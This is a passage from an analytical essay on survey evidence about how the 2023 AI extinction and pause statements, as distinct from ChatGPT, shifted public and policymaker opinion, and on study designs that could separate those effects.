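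Since then the national figure has hardly moved. The June 2026 figure, from eight months after the superintelligence statement, matches the one from 2023. While the average stayed flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

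A Swiss study has a similar gap between its two surveys. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, about using AI for decisions such as diagnosing patients, hiring staff and granting loans. The share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, while AI's share of Swiss news tripled. Both 2023 statements also came out between the surveys, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. But they had told participants that AI meant software like Siri, so fear of extinction is an unlikely reason for opposing its use in loan decisions. They suspect that news about chatbots' errors and biases caused the rise.

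Surveys about more advanced AI conflict on whether opinion changed. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in April and May 2023 than in late 2021, and were more opposed to building AI with humanlike minds. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena, who also compared 2021 with 2023, found no significant change in whether people thought developers should build artificial general intelligence, according to *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024). Anthis and colleagues name ChatGPT and the pause letter as reasons people began thinking about the danger. They also name an earlier event, a Google engineer's claim in June 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, after which the company dismissed him.

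### A fear that rose before the letters

The Monmouth poll is unusually valuable because its interviewers asked about human survival two months before the pause letter. They found that 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 percent in April 2015. The poll's margin of error was 5.7 points, but if the 2015 poll was equally imprecise for its sample size, the 11-point rise is nearly three times its standard error.

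Other worries about AI barely changed between 2015 and 2023. The share of Americans who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent, and the share who expected AI to do society more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent. Fear of extinction had therefore grown separately from these other worries, and most Americans already had some of it before the first of the four warnings.

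The rise in worry between the two polls can't simply be attributed to ChatGPT, because the polls were eight years apart. Also, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If two months of headlines about ChatGPT had caused the rise, those who had heard a lot should have been more worried.

The Monmouth figure doesn't fill the gap at the start of YouGov's extinction series either, because Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and asked about a threat to humanity's existence, whereas YouGov asked online about the end of the human race. YouGov's 46 percent in April 2023 is lower than Monmouth's 55 percent in January, but the pause letter presumably didn't reduce concern.

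### Local officials want rules

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022. They asked 504 others the same questions in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

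Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots, or in what they expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or democracy. This suggests that officials became more convinced that the government should do something about AI, but agreed no more than before on what it should do. A sudden surge of interest in AI might well have that effect.

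The survey could easily have missed real changes, though. The researchers showed each official only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year. The difference between the two years' percentages therefore has a standard error of about five points. The results on AI's impacts also depended on how the researchers treated officials who answered "I don't know". They found no significant change when they counted those answers as neutral. When they instead estimated what these officials would have answered, they found significantly more pessimism about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

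Like Pew's series, the survey can't separate the effects of events that happened close together. By the second round, officials had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out while that round was under way. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, but they can't rule out other influences. They did not ask about extinction, so their results can't show whether either statement changed what officials feared most.

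They did run the nearest thing to a persuasion experiment on officials. Before asking about AI's effect up to 2100, they invited a random group of them to think about local children who might still be alive then. This did not significantly change their answers, but it was a reminder of the distant future and contained no warning about AI.

### Designs that could separate the causes

Better-timed surveys could separate ChatGPT's effect from a statement's, but hardly anyone collected suitable data in 2023.

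An **interrupted time series** needs many readings of the same question before and after a date. Researchers estimate the trend in the earlier readings, extend it past the date, and check whether later readings depart from it. A simple version is

worry = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the statement

where "after" is 0 before the statement and 1 afterwards, and the time since the statement counts as 0 until it comes out. The trend that was already under way is b, any sudden jump is c, and any change in the trend is d. If ChatGPT was steadily making people more worried and the extinction statement added nothing, b would be positive and c and d would be close to zero.

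For the 2023 statements, this would require a question about extinction that a pollster had asked every week or month since well before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Jones came close, asking Americans each week from 2020 whether they supported the development of AI. He published his last update in April 2022, and an automated version, which questions 11 people a day, started in April 2024. ChatGPT's launch and both 2023 statements fell in the gap between the two series.

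In the daily series, support for further development rose until about 18 April 2025, give or take several weeks, and then fell by nearly one point a year on a scale from −3 to 3. Jones calls this analysis speculative because he estimated the date from the data instead of testing one chosen in advance. But in YouGov's polls, concern about extinction also rose between March and June 2025. The two surveys therefore suggest that opinion of AI began to worsen that spring, about six months before the superintelligence statement.

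Jones publishes his data, so anyone could look in them for an effect of that statement, but only a large one would be detectable. With eleven respondents a day, each month has about 330. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the difference between two months has a standard error of 0.13. The statement would have had to lower support by about 0.26 points at once for the effect to show, which is half of the fall between the first month of the series and May 2026.

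A newer survey, *Americans on AI*, would be better for measuring the effect of the next statement. The research organisation NORC runs it every two weeks, asking 1,000 to 2,000 adults a consistent set of questions. Six rounds of 1,500 people before a statement and six after would give a standard error of about one point after weighting, or about two if the researchers also had to estimate trends. They could then detect a jump of four points. A fairly persuasive warning read by a fifth of the public might produce a jump of two points, which would still be hard to detect.

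The **comparison within one survey** is possible only when a statement happens to come out while interviews are under way. Researchers can then compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. A slow change like the spread of ChatGPT has little effect over a few days. The extinction statement suits this design well, because eight days passed before the next major event, the announcement of the British summit.

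At least two suitable surveys were probably in progress on 30 May 2023. One was the second round of Hatz and colleagues' survey of officials. The other was an additional survey of 1,099 Americans, which Anthis and colleagues ran between May and July and which included questions about slowing AI development. If the data include interview dates, researchers could still compare answers given before and after 30 May. They would have to check that early and late respondents were similar, since keen participants tend to reply first. They might also have few interviews. With 150 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be nearly six percentage points.

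In the **comparison with other worries**, researchers would assume that ChatGPT raised many worries about AI, including worries about jobs and cheating, while a statement about extinction mainly raised worry about extinction. They would then subtract the change in worry about jobs, for example, from the change in worry about extinction and attribute the difference to the statement.

Subtracting the rise in worry about jobs from the rise in worry about extinction assumes that the two would have risen equally without a statement. The Monmouth polls show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Between 2015 and January 2023, before the pause letter, worry about extinction rose by 11 points and worry about jobs by one, a difference of ten points. If Monmouth had polled in April 2023 instead of January, that difference would have looked like the effect of the letter.

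The comparison could also underestimate a statement's effect, because subtracting other worries could remove part of it. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of immediate harm too. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the signed statements from that of Hinton's interviews or Yudkowsky's essay, which were also about extinction. It would work best in a repeated survey that included both questions in every round.

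Nobody appears to have published a study that applies any of these designs to the four warnings. The main reason is a lack of data. Few of the American polls AI Impacts lists took place before the pause letter, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that comparable long-term data on opinion about AI is rare. It names two recurring YouGov surveys among the exceptions, but one is about losing jobs to automation and the other is about whether robots will become more intelligent than people.

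### Why extreme risk?

Supporters of the statements can accept most of this and still argue that, although governments acted on AI because of ChatGPT, some of them acted on extreme risk because of the statements.

Legislation in the American states gives this reply some support. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022. Hatz and colleagues report that some states passed laws restricting profiling, others passed laws on deepfakes in political advertising, and several set up groups to study AI. The local officials had similar preferences. Across both years, 80 percent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 76 percent favoured retraining for workers at risk from automation. If this is how politicians normally respond to a surge of interest in AI, something else must explain why Britain held a summit largely about catastrophe.

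But state legislators could read the extinction statement as easily as Rishi Sunak could, and it didn't lead most of them to focus on catastrophic risks. Sunak had also heard the warning in person from three chief executives, six days before the statement came out. The contrast between Britain and the states suggests that private access mattered at least as much as the published statement. It is only suggestive, because a prime minister also has more reason than a state legislator to think about international dangers.

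Official records could settle more of this, especially drafts of the British summit's aims from before and after 30 May 2023. If officials were already writing about loss of control in mid-May, the subject did not come from the statement. If the early drafts were about growth and technical standards, and catastrophe appeared only in June, the supporters' case would be much stronger. The Center for AI Safety's correspondence with the chief executives might show whether Downing Street saw the text early. In Washington, drafts of Biden's executive order would show when officials added the reference to models that evade human control, and who suggested it.

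Researchers could run another test without waiting for private papers. Stanford HAI counts how often legislators mention AI, and researchers could use the same debates to measure what share of those mentions concerned extinction or loss of control each week. ChatGPT should have raised the total number of mentions. If the statements drew attention to these risks, the share should have jumped in several countries at once in the weeks after 29 March and 30 May. If it was already rising in February, that would suggest the cause was ChatGPT, or the journalists and researchers who connected it to extinction before anyone signed a letter.

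### The statements were part of the surge

The surge after ChatGPT partly produced the statements, so the two were not independent causes. The pause letter asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody could have asked in that form before GPT-4 existed. Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, had turned to policy a few weeks earlier because of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The surge also gave the statements an audience. When Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark warned about highly intelligent machines in a British newspaper in 2014, years before the surge, no government called a summit in response.

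When two causes strengthen each other, nobody can neatly divide their combined effect between them. Suppose the number of newspaper articles about extinction risk from AI in a given month would have been as follows.

| | No statement | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| **No ChatGPT** | 10 | 12 |
| **ChatGPT** | 20 | 50 |

With both ChatGPT and the statement, there are 40 more articles than with neither. Without the statement, 30 of the 50 articles would disappear, and without ChatGPT, 38 would. Those losses add up to 68, far more than 40, because most of the increase needed both causes and so is counted twice. It could therefore be true both that ChatGPT was necessary and that the statement made a large difference.

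The comparison along the bottom row shows the effect of the organisers' decision, because ChatGPT had already been released when they decided whether to publish. In this example, publishing adds 30 articles. The critics' point that the statement would have gone almost unnoticed in 2021 is consistent with this, since it adds only two articles in the top row.

The same dependence makes it hard to remove ChatGPT's influence statistically. Adjusting for general interest in AI, as measured by searches, news coverage or mentions in legislatures, would also remove part of the statements' effect, because those measures include responses to the statements. When Senator Josh Hawley asked witnesses about the pause letter in May 2023, for example, he added to that year's mentions of AI in Congress.
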